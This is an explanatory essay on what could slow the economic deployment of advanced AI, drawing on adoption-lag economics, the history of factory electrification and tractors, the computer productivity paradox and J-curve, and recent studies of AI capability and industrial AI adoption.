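# What could slow the economic deployment of advanced AI: weak demand, complementary investment and organizational inertia

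## What lies between a capable AI system and its economic use

An AI system's capability is what it can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is the use of AI in real production, in place of people or alongside them. Deployment usually trails capability, as it did with electric motors and computers. Economists define the adoption lag as the time between a technology becoming available and its reaching a stated level of use. Any forecast of AI's effects on output, wages and jobs depends on the length of this lag. A brake is any force that makes deployment slower or smaller than capability and cost alone would allow.

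AI capability was rising very fast in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks it with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon of public models doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In its November 18 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that, without help, its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

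Firms nevertheless organize most work around people, and so do the companies that build these systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September post, announced an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to release. The writer Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but noted that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

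### From invention to reorganization

A new technology reaches the economy in stages. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, distinguish four: the invention of a method, its development into a product, the product's adoption by people and firms, and the reorganization of work, law and custom around it. They use "diffusion" only for the last stage. Here it has the broader meaning usual in economics, the spread of a technology across firms and households and its increasing use within each.

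AI capabilities improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human ever had. Training has also brought large gains in code and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Progress is harder to make and to measure where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful. Even so, the best recent model was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

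A good test score is only partial evidence that a product can do a customer's job dependably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes people with little background in it, such as new hires or contractors, and an employee who knows the project gets more done in eight hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also come with full instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no algorithm can grade.

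Tests on real work give lower figures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the leading models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard for an employee. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers paid freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared, and in 15.8% with Claude Fable 5,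 which Anthropic has since superseded.

The size of the gap depends on the required success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon on internal work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is Naam's own reconstruction, and it uses a general capability index in place of tests that METR did not run. Some of the tasks that employees give to agents may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The Epoch and freelance results show a gap in the same direction, but its size is much less certain.

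People adopt a tool only as fast as they learn to use it and come to trust it. Adoption starts slowly because cautious buyers want a track record, which only earlier users can provide. It takes longer where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but, in hospitals, missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

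Reorganization means changing processes, job descriptions, contracts, and sometimes laws and norms. *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to the electrification of factories. Each stage also needs its own measure: benchmarks for inventions, studies of how much a tool helps its users for products, surveys for adoption, and economic statistics for reorganization. Models can therefore set benchmark records for a long time while economic statistics hardly change, even when both measurements are accurate.

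Progress in AI can depend on deployment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to put cars on real roads to collect the data for the next version. If most AI work is like driving, each advance must wait for the previous one to spread. If it is more like chess, which AI can learn without real-world use, or if skill at writing software carries over to other fields, laboratories can improve AI much faster than customers adopt it. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier machines forced employers to reorganize the work, and that bold new firms might drive out slower rivals. Much of the disagreement about adoption lags is about whether these two things will happen.

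### The adoption curve

Use of a new technology typically grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Plotted against time it makes an S, and the usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

share(t) = ceiling / (1 + exp(−speed × (t − midpoint)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of all possible use that the technology has reached at time t. The ceiling is the share at which it finally settles, the midpoint is the date when it reaches half the ceiling, and the speed determines how quickly the share rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 divided by the speed, so a speed of 0.5 per year means nearly nine years.

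One derivation of this curve, adapted from the study of epidemics, assumes that a non-user is more likely to switch the more users there already are. Growth in any year is then speed × share × (1 − share / ceiling), which is small at first because there are few users to learn from and small at the end because few people are left to convert. Other assumptions lead to the same shape, so a good fit does not prove that imitation is the cause.

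In the classic application, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed corn in American states and districts, and so reduced the large differences between places to differences in three numbers. Griliches (1960) called them origin, slope and ceiling, and saw similar curves for farm machinery and for doctors' use of new drugs. The slope corresponds to the speed in the formula. The origin is a starting date, which Stokey (2018) gives as the date of 10% penetration. If that means 10% of the ceiling, the origin comes before the midpoint by 2.2 divided by the speed.

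A brake on adoption can lower the ceiling, reduce the speed or delay the midpoint. Tractors had a late midpoint among corn growers because early models could not drive between rows of corn without crushing the crop, so these farmers had no use for them at any price until a more versatile design arrived, by the 1930s. The table applies one brake at a time to a hypothetical technology with a ceiling of 80%, a speed of 0.5 a year and a midpoint in year 10. In the case with reduced speed, the technology still reaches a tenth of its ceiling on the same date, so its midpoint moves to about year 14.

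| Share of possible use (%) | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | 40 | 74 | 79 | 80 |
| Midpoint five years later | 6 | 40 | 74 | 80 |
| Half the speed | 20 | 43 | 64 | 78 |
| Half the ceiling | 20 | 37 | 40 | 40 |

A later midpoint or a lower speed delays deployment, while a lower ceiling limits how far it eventually goes. In year 10, the slowed technology and the capped one are both at 20%, and the capped one is growing faster, by 5 percentage points a year against 3.75. By year 30 the difference between them is enormous. METR runs into the same difficulty when it considers fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, because the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth and small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Early adoption figures for AI are therefore weak evidence about how far adoption will eventually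 go.

The ceiling on adoption can also move. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared a fixed curve with one that allowed the ceiling to shift, the technology to change and users to abandon it. The flexible curve better fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. AI changes much faster than wheat, so a ceiling estimated for one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next.

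Adoption is much lower when measured by working hours than by number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Income and spending

Productivity is output per unit of input, usually measured as output per hour of work. Economists also use total factor productivity, the output growth that measured labor and capital do not explain. To a first approximation, a technology raises output per hour by the share of hours in which people use it, multiplied by the gain in those hours. By one estimate for 2024, people used AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, with an overall productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour with AI yielded about 25% more than an hour without it.

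The labor share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour. If an hour of work produces $100 of output and pays $60, the labor share is 60%. If AI raises the output to $120 and pay stays the same, the share falls to 50%, even though no worker earns less.

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of each extra dollar of income that a household spends. A household that gets $100 more and spends $60 of it has a propensity of 0.6. Households with little savings tend to spend more of each extra dollar than rich ones.

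One person's spending is another person's income. A nurse pays a plumber, who pays a grocer. If everyone spends 60% of any extra income, an extra $100 of spending leads to another $60, then $36, and the total approaches $250, provided that idle workers and machines are available to meet the orders. The same chain works in reverse when spending falls. Money that a household saves drops out of the chain unless somebody else borrows and spends it, such as a firm building a data center. Aggregate demand is the total of consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

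### The kinds of brake

Complementary investment is the spending on redesign, training, data, software and equipment that a new technology needs to produce more than a small return. This investment takes time, so it can slow adoption. Where firms never find it worth the cost, it also limits how widely the technology is eventually adopted.

Organizations and institutions can slow deployment. Managers and staff keep to their habits, and lawmakers, licensing bodies, courts and voters decide what a machine may do. A long approval process delays deployment, while a permanent rule that a licensed person must do the work limits how far it can go.

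Demand for an industry's products limits how much AI it has reason to use. When automation makes a good cheaper, customers usually buy more of it, but how much more varies by good, and at some point they may want no more at any price.

Automation could weaken demand across all industries at once. Wages pay for much of what firms sell, so if automation reduces wages faster than other spending grows, firms may find too few buyers for what they could produce. It is unclear whether they would then automate less, or automate more to cut costs.

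Shortages of chips and electric power limit supply by restricting how many AI systems can run at once and raising the price of running them. They would do so even if every firm had reorganized and every customer wanted to buy.

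## Why factories took forty years to electrify

The electrification of American factories is the standard example of a useful technology that took decades to pay off. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it is useful in most industries and keeps improving for decades. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to run machinery in 1883. Yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Their share passed half only around 1919, almost four decades after Edison's first sales, and reached 78% in 1929. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David drew a parallel with computers, which firms were buying in large numbers while productivity growth stayed low.

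### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time. Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel drove most factories. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes that could also let fire spread. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. By estimates from the time, turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Owners therefore kept machines close to the engine, which favored buildings of several stories.

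At first, owners who bought electric motors put them where the engine had stood and kept the shafts, so nothing changed on the factory floor. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This saved money where cheap power was some distance away, as at Taftville, where the electricity came from a dam upriver. It also suited small plants, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. For a large plant with a good engine, steam usually remained cheaper.

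In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. With group drive, a manager could stop one department while the others ran, or run one at night without turning the other shafts. A typical plant saved 20 to 25% of its coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%. The other benefits were worth at least as much. Related machines could stand together in one shop, which could be in a wing of the building. A broken shaft stopped only one group. Owners no longer needed holes in the floors for belts, and many paid less for fire insurance.

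The last step was unit drive, a separate motor for each machine. It eliminated shafts but often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as a single motor driving the same group of machines, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load and the machines in a group rarely all peaked at once. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive and somewhat less to run. Neither difference mattered much, because driving machinery probably made up about a twentieth of production costs. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times the power.

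He cared most about what a factory could do once the shafts were gone. It could place machines in the order of the work, so that material needed little carrying between operations. Cranes could travel overhead, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy piece instead of moving the piece. Light reached the floor, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized factory reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

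A firm could get only part of the gains from electrification in an old building. In a multi-story factory, material had to move up and down between operations, and a crane could serve only one floor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, stress that unit drive made single-story factories with a linear layout possible. These buildings were also cheaper, since their walls did not have to brace heavy shafting. The motor was a small part of the investment. Most of the return depended on a new building, new machine tools and a new arrangement of work, and a firm that bought only the motor saved only a little on coal.

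### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show how late the return came. The last two columns are indexes for American manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors, share of drive capacity (%) | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from almost none of factories' drive capacity to half of it, while output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Over the next ten years, output per unit of capital rose by half and output per hour rose by 72%. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. This growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups,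 which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most where electrification went furthest.

But electricity does not account for all five points. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Expensive labor gave employers a reason to reorganize and to keep reliable workers, and David and Wright treat it as a second, largely independent cause of the surge. The First World War may also have held back investment in new factories, in which case some of the 1920s growth was catching up. In Japan, where factories electrified over the same years, productivity growth rose much less abruptly, from 2.2% a year to 4.3%.

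### Which causes of delay apply to AI

David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. An owner who has already paid for a plant compares its running cost with the full cost of a new one. Suppose a steam-driven plant costs $100 per unit of output to run, an electric one costs $85, and building either adds $25 per unit. The owner of a steam plant keeps it because $100 is less than the $110 full cost of an electric one. A newcomer has to build a plant either way, so it chooses electric at $110 over steam at $125. Electrification then goes only as fast as old plants wear out or the industry expands. Devine found the same pattern among electric utilities, which had more success selling to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power.

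AI has no close equivalent of the old building, because it reaches office workers through computers they already have. A firm may still have to scrap its procedures, its older software and the way it divides work into jobs. Unlike a boiler, these have no date by which they must be replaced, so the same arithmetic could apply to them for longer, although the sum at stake is often smaller.

Expensive power held factories back too. In 1909, factories themselves generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Utilities then built large steam turbines and joined small networks into regional ones, and their rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. By 1919, utilities supplied 57% of motor capacity. The price of computing and the supply of chips similarly affect the adoption of AI. But AI is easier to deliver, because a firm can buy it over its existing internet connection,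 while a factory had to wait for a utility to serve its district.

Factories also lacked suitable equipment and people who knew how to use it. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build machines that connected directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor only as a trend. From 1905 the utility Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free. AI companies now send engineers to large customers for much the same reason, because those firms' records and programs were designed for people at screens. The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because AI systems, unlike motors, can help with this work by writing much of the software that connects them to a firm's other systems.

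Slow learning is the cause of the delay that applies best to AI. Until the 1890s most manufacturers thought of electricity as a way to bring power to a factory. Some then saw that it could distribute power inside the factory, and later that it could change how the factory worked. A General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926. An employer who gives staff a chatbot but changes no procedures has done something close to putting a motor on the old line shaft. David (2000) argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organization, laws and habits of mind, which typically take decades to put in place. Firms also spend money on approaches they later abandon. Because official statistics miss much of this spending, measured productivity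 can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

### Knowledge that is lost when a plant closes

Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, turned the historians' explanation into a model and asked whether it could produce a delay of the right length. In their model a plant's output is

y = z × A^(1−ν) × F(k, l)^ν

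Here k and l are the plant's capital and labor, and F combines them in the usual way. z is the productivity that all plants share, and A is the plant's own. The exponent ν, set at 0.85, determines how quickly returns diminish as a plant grows.

A new plant starts with the productivity, A, of the newest design. A then changes by random steps, which tend to raise it while the plant is young, as managers and workers learn to run it. Each period the owner decides whether to keep the plant open or close it. Closing frees the manager to prepare a new plant with the latest design, but everything learned at the old plant is lost. New technology therefore spreads only as old plants close and new ones grow. Atkeson and Kehoe chose the size of the random steps to match American data from 1988 on how factories of different ages hire, shrink and close.

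They then let designs improve faster from 1869, by enough to raise the long-run growth of output per hour from 1.6% to 3.3% a year. In the model, plants built since 1869 take 45 years to produce half of all output. Electric motors actually took 50 years from the same date to supply half of factory power. Output per hour in the model keeps growing at 1.6% for the first thirty years, which matches the actual rate, then grows at 2.4% from 1899 to 1929, when the actual rate was 2.6%.

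The delay comes from the knowledge in old plants. When designs improve slowly, plants last longer and learn more. In the slow economy of 1869, the average plant was 2.21 times as productive as one just opened on the newest design, compared with 1.24 times in the fast economy. A new electric factory was at first only slightly better in design than an old steam one, and few owners would give up so much experience for it. Atkeson and Kehoe tested this by starting the model with plants that had only the fast economy's smaller stock of knowledge. The time to reach half adoption fell to 27 years, and growth reached 3.2% a year almost at once. Growth also jumped to 3.2% when they put the improvement into z, the productivity shared by all plants, so that existing plants could use it without closing.

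The model's close match with history is partly due to modeling choices. It counts every plant built from 1869 as electric, although no motor drove factory machinery until the 1880s. The result is also sensitive to ν. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.9 lengthens the time to reach 50% from 45 years to 57. The model does not include the price of electricity, so it cannot show that cheap power was unimportant. The time from 5% to 50% is a better test because it depends less on the starting date. It is 19 years in the model and 20 in the data.

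If an existing firm can use AI without giving up what it knows, AI works like a rise in z in the model, and the gains come quickly. If a firm must rebuild itself around AI, old firms have the same reason to keep their old methods that factory owners had. Atkeson and Kehoe asked which case applied to information technology but did not claim to answer. They also noted that growth just before computers was already fast, which in their model means firms had less accumulated knowledge to lose. When growth rose from 3.3% to 5% a year in the model, new technology reached half of output in 14 years, compared with 45 years when firms had more knowledge built up in the old technology.

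### Adoption lags in other places and technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. That is close to the forty years that motors took to reach half of factory power, but it measures the time until a technology arrives in a country, not until it is widely used. Comin and Hobijn inferred this lag from the shape of each country's adoption curve. In their model, the first versions of a technology add a lot and later versions add less, so the bend in the curve shows how long ago the technology arrived.

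Lags vary widely around the average. In a draft paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported a mean of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries 18%. It is therefore hard to predict how long a technology's lag will be just from knowing that it is major and new.

Lags have become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived faster throughout the two centuries, even well before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and estimated that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. This probably overstates the change, because a technology invented in 2005 has not existed long enough to show a lag of 50 years, so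 the slowest arrivals are missing from the data. The trend in older technologies is better evidence because they have had time to arrive.

Technologies now arrive faster, but poor countries still use them less intensively. Comin and Mestieri (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, 2018) found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had converged while the extent of use had diverged. Fink and colleagues estimated that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*) found that technologies do not follow the S-shaped logistic curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The curve therefore suits a count of AI users better than a count of hours worked with AI.

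Countries that electrified later than the United States sometimes did so faster. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories, which used borrowed technology, were more electrified than American ones by 1930. David and Wright attribute this speed to latecomers not having to repeat the pioneer's mistakes. Much of the American delay was therefore time spent inventing turbines, alternating-current networks and suitable machine tools, and working out how to use them. Once that work was done, adoption took closer to twenty years.

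### The tractor dispute

American farmers took about half a century to replace horses with tractors, and economists disagree about whether anything was holding them back. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri modeled the years from 1910 to 1960 with no barriers to adoption. Habit doesn't slow the farmers in their model, who choose whichever method is cheaper. Adoption is still slow, because early tractors were poor and farm labor was cheap. Horses required more labor than tractors, so they became the more expensive choice only when wages rose.

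Daniel Gross emphasizes the limits of early tractors. Farmers quickly adopted them for plowing and harvesting wheat, long before tractors suited corn or cotton. He describes a series of separate adoptions, each beginning only after new equipment made another use possible.

Both accounts have the tractor improving over time, but they differ on whether something held farmers back from adopting it. Manuelli and Seshadri argue that nothing did, and that a farmer who kept horses in 1925 was often right to do so. Data on the number of tractors cannot settle this, because both accounts produce a slow S-shaped curve. Wages help to distinguish them. If labor cost was decisive, adoption should speed up when wages rise, even for uses where the equipment had long been available. Factory electrification is ambiguous in the same way, because wages had risen so much by the 1920s.

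The frictionless account implies that firms will adopt AI quickly once it is dependable and costs less than the people who do the work. It also implies that if AI lowered wages, adoption would slow because people would be cheaper to keep. On Gross's account, adoption would be uneven, fast in software and slow wherever a task needs tools or data that nobody has yet supplied.

### What these histories can show about software

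Electrification is only one of many precedents for forecasting AI. Technologies have spread at such different speeds that a forecaster can find a case to support almost any date. Steam took 60 to 70 years to supply half of American factory power. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, took decades to replace its operators with automatic switches. Generative AI was widely used by the public within two years of ChatGPT's release.

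David chose electrification as an example because computers already seemed slow to raise productivity, so it is not independent evidence that new technologies are slow. Electrification also succeeded, and technologies that never found a large use rarely get a history like Devine's. The cases with such histories therefore tell us little about how often adoption stops at a low level. The forty years also depend on starting the count at Edison's first sales, when good motors of more than one horsepower did not exist. Counting from 1899, when the share of motors was still below 5%, gives twenty years.

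Electrification is only one case, but it shows that firms can own a superior technology for years and gain little from it, for reasons that were sensible at the time. It also suggests looking for the obstacle in the buildings and working methods that the old technology required. It is a weaker guide to how long the obstacle will last with AI, because software doesn't require new buildings and a supplier can improve it for every customer on the same day. AI is also improving faster than the electric motor did between 1899 and 1919, with the length of the tasks it can complete doubling every few months. Rapid improvement shortens the wait for a product that is good enough, but it can also lead a cautious firm to hold off, since next year's system may make this year's redesign obsolete. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made the same argument for waiting about earlier technologies in 1976.

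New factories led electrification, and new firms may do the same for AI. In the 1988 data that Atkeson and Kehoe used, each generation of new plants kept gaining a larger share of manufacturing jobs for about 20 years. A company built around AI needs no factory and may need few employees, so it could grow much faster. It would still have to win customers from established firms, and the histories of motors and tractors include no competitor like it.

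## Computers, hidden investment and the delay in productivity

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for about two decades, but productivity growth had slowed. Economists call this the Solow paradox. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, output per hour grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, and growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2% to 0.3%.

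The surge in productivity growth came about eight years after Solow's remark. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in output per hour at nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Computers became cheaper and better throughout, so their quality alone cannot explain why productivity growth sped up and then slowed again.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviewed explanations for the delay in productivity gains from computers. The simplest is that computers were a small part of the economy's capital, so even a high return on them would add little to total output. Another is that statisticians measure output badly in services such as banking and health care, where many of the computers were used. A further explanation, which economists could test on company records, is that computers paid off only in firms that also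 changed how they worked.

### What company records showed

In a 2003 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared the growth of computer capital with the growth of productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, over intervals of different lengths. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost, which is a normal return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Computers do not improve with age, so Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the firms had made other changes that took years to complete.

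They and Timothy Bresnahan then looked for those changes. They surveyed large firms in 1995 and 1996 about how work was organized, including whether teams managed themselves and how much say workers had over their methods, and matched the answers to computer and financial records for about 300 firms. Firms with more computers tended to give workers more discretion and to employ more educated people. Computers also raised output more in firms that organized work this way. This is weaker evidence of cause than the 2003 result, because the survey recorded each firm's organization only once, and good managers may both buy computers and run the firm well.

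Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 review, which *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites among the reasons not to expect quick gains from AI, describes a maker of medical products that bought computer-controlled machines able to switch quickly between products. Its workers had learned on the old machines that stopping for a changeover was expensive, so they kept running long batches, and the firm gained little from the new machines. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with hand-picked young employees. The machines worked so well there that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

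Investors seemed to know about this extra work. In 2002 Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that the stock market valued a firm about $10 higher for each dollar of computers it owned. If a dollar of hardware is worth a dollar, the other $9 must reflect something that tends to come with it, such as new processes and trained staff, which economists call intangible capital.

### The productivity J-curve

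Official statistics count most of this spending as a cost rather than an investment. Syverson gives the example of a firm that pays a team to redesign the organization. If the same team had put up an office building, statisticians would have counted the building as output. The redesign may be worth as much, but the accounts show only the wages.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them stop producing and redesign the work. In year 3 they return to production, and the new methods let the 100 workers produce 110 units. In the table, the value of the redesign is the output the ten workers would otherwise have produced.

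| Year | Counted output | Hidden investment | Total output | Change in measured productivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | +22 |
| 4 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

In year 1 measured productivity falls by 10%, although nobody has become less efficient. In year 3 it jumps by 22%, which overstates the gain in efficiency. Part of the jump is recovery from the dip, and part is the return on 20 worker-years of redesign, which the statistics don't count as an input. If the redesign must earn 25% a year to cover its wear and a normal profit, it accounts for 5 of the 10 extra units, and only the other 5 are a true gain in efficiency. Plotted over time, measured productivity looks roughly like a letter J.

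Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, derived the size of the error for a whole economy. Let a be the official growth rate of total factor productivity, which is growth in counted output minus the growth in capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. True output also includes hidden investment, which makes up a share h of the total and grows at rate i. True inputs include the stock of intangible capital, which earns a share c of total output and grows at rate u. True productivity growth is then

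true growth = (1 − h) × a + h × i − c × u

The middle term adds the output that statisticians missed, and the last removes the growth due to the input they missed. Subtracting this from the official rate gives

error = h × (a − i) + c × u

The official figure is too low when the error is negative. If the hidden stock earns about as much each year as firms invest in it, h is about equal to c. If measured productivity is also nearly flat, the official figure is too low as long as hidden investment grows faster than the hidden stock. This is normal early on, when firms have almost no hidden stock. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing and adding to output, and the official figure becomes too high.

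The same official rate of productivity growth can therefore go with quite different true rates. Suppose official growth is 1% a year and hidden investment equals 5% of total output. Early in a technology's spread, hidden investment might grow by 40% a year and the stock built up from it by 20%, while the stock earns 2% of output. True growth would then be about 2.6%. Twenty years later, hidden investment might grow by 3% and the stock by 10%, while the stock earns 6% of output. True growth would then be 0.5%.

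Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden stock from stock prices, as the 2002 study had done. Where a firm's market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they attributed the difference to intangibles that accompanied that investment. Counting the intangibles linked to research, software and computer hardware, they estimated that the level of total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the J-curve effect came from software, and the effect was still going on. They found a small but growing effect for AI.

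Stock prices are an unreliable measure of hidden investment, because they also rise when investors are too optimistic or when a firm gains the power to charge more. Even if the estimates are right, they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The gap between the adjusted and official figures widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2017, while growth in output per hour fell by about half, or roughly 1.5 points. The J-curve therefore explains why the gains from computers came late better than it explains why they faded.

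The cost of a redesign can slow deployment. Mismeasurement by itself doesn't, since a manager has no reason to care how statisticians classify the redesign. In the example, the firm gives up 20 units of output before it gains any, and needs two years at the higher output to make up the loss. A firm that is short of cash, or that doubts the new methods will work, may never start. If it starts and the redesign fails, its output dips in the same way but doesn't rise later.

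### Two tests on AI

The best evidence on how AI affects whole businesses comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers' AI use in 2017 and 2021 to performance records for tens of thousands of businesses over nearly a decade. The surveys defined AI as systems that learn from their surroundings and make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which in a factory could mean cameras that spot defects. The data end in 2022, before most firms had tried a chatbot.

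Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants. Because plants choose whether to use AI, McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate its effect by using differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back. This method gave an estimated productivity loss of about 44%, which they interpret as the loss at plants on the margin of adopting AI, not at a typical user. Few plants could survive such a loss for long, so the direction of this estimate is more believable than its size.

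Some of the losses were real rather than an effect of accounting. Plants using AI built up more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests disruption on the factory floor. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had worked before. Perhaps managers who installed a forecasting system stopped following the routines that had caught problems early. Office firms that adopt AI could lose useful routines in the same way.

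Over a longer period, the early adopters grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per hour from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These gains cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate what an adopter could expect at the start. McElheran and colleagues do not know the year each plant adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasts. A plant's loss may overstate its firm's loss, because plants in the same firm that did not use AI had much higher output per hour.

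McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of manufacturing plants reported any use of AI in 2021. Managers most often cited cost or the lack of a suitable use as reasons for not adopting it. Plants that were already more productive were no more likely to use AI, but larger plants and those with structured management were.

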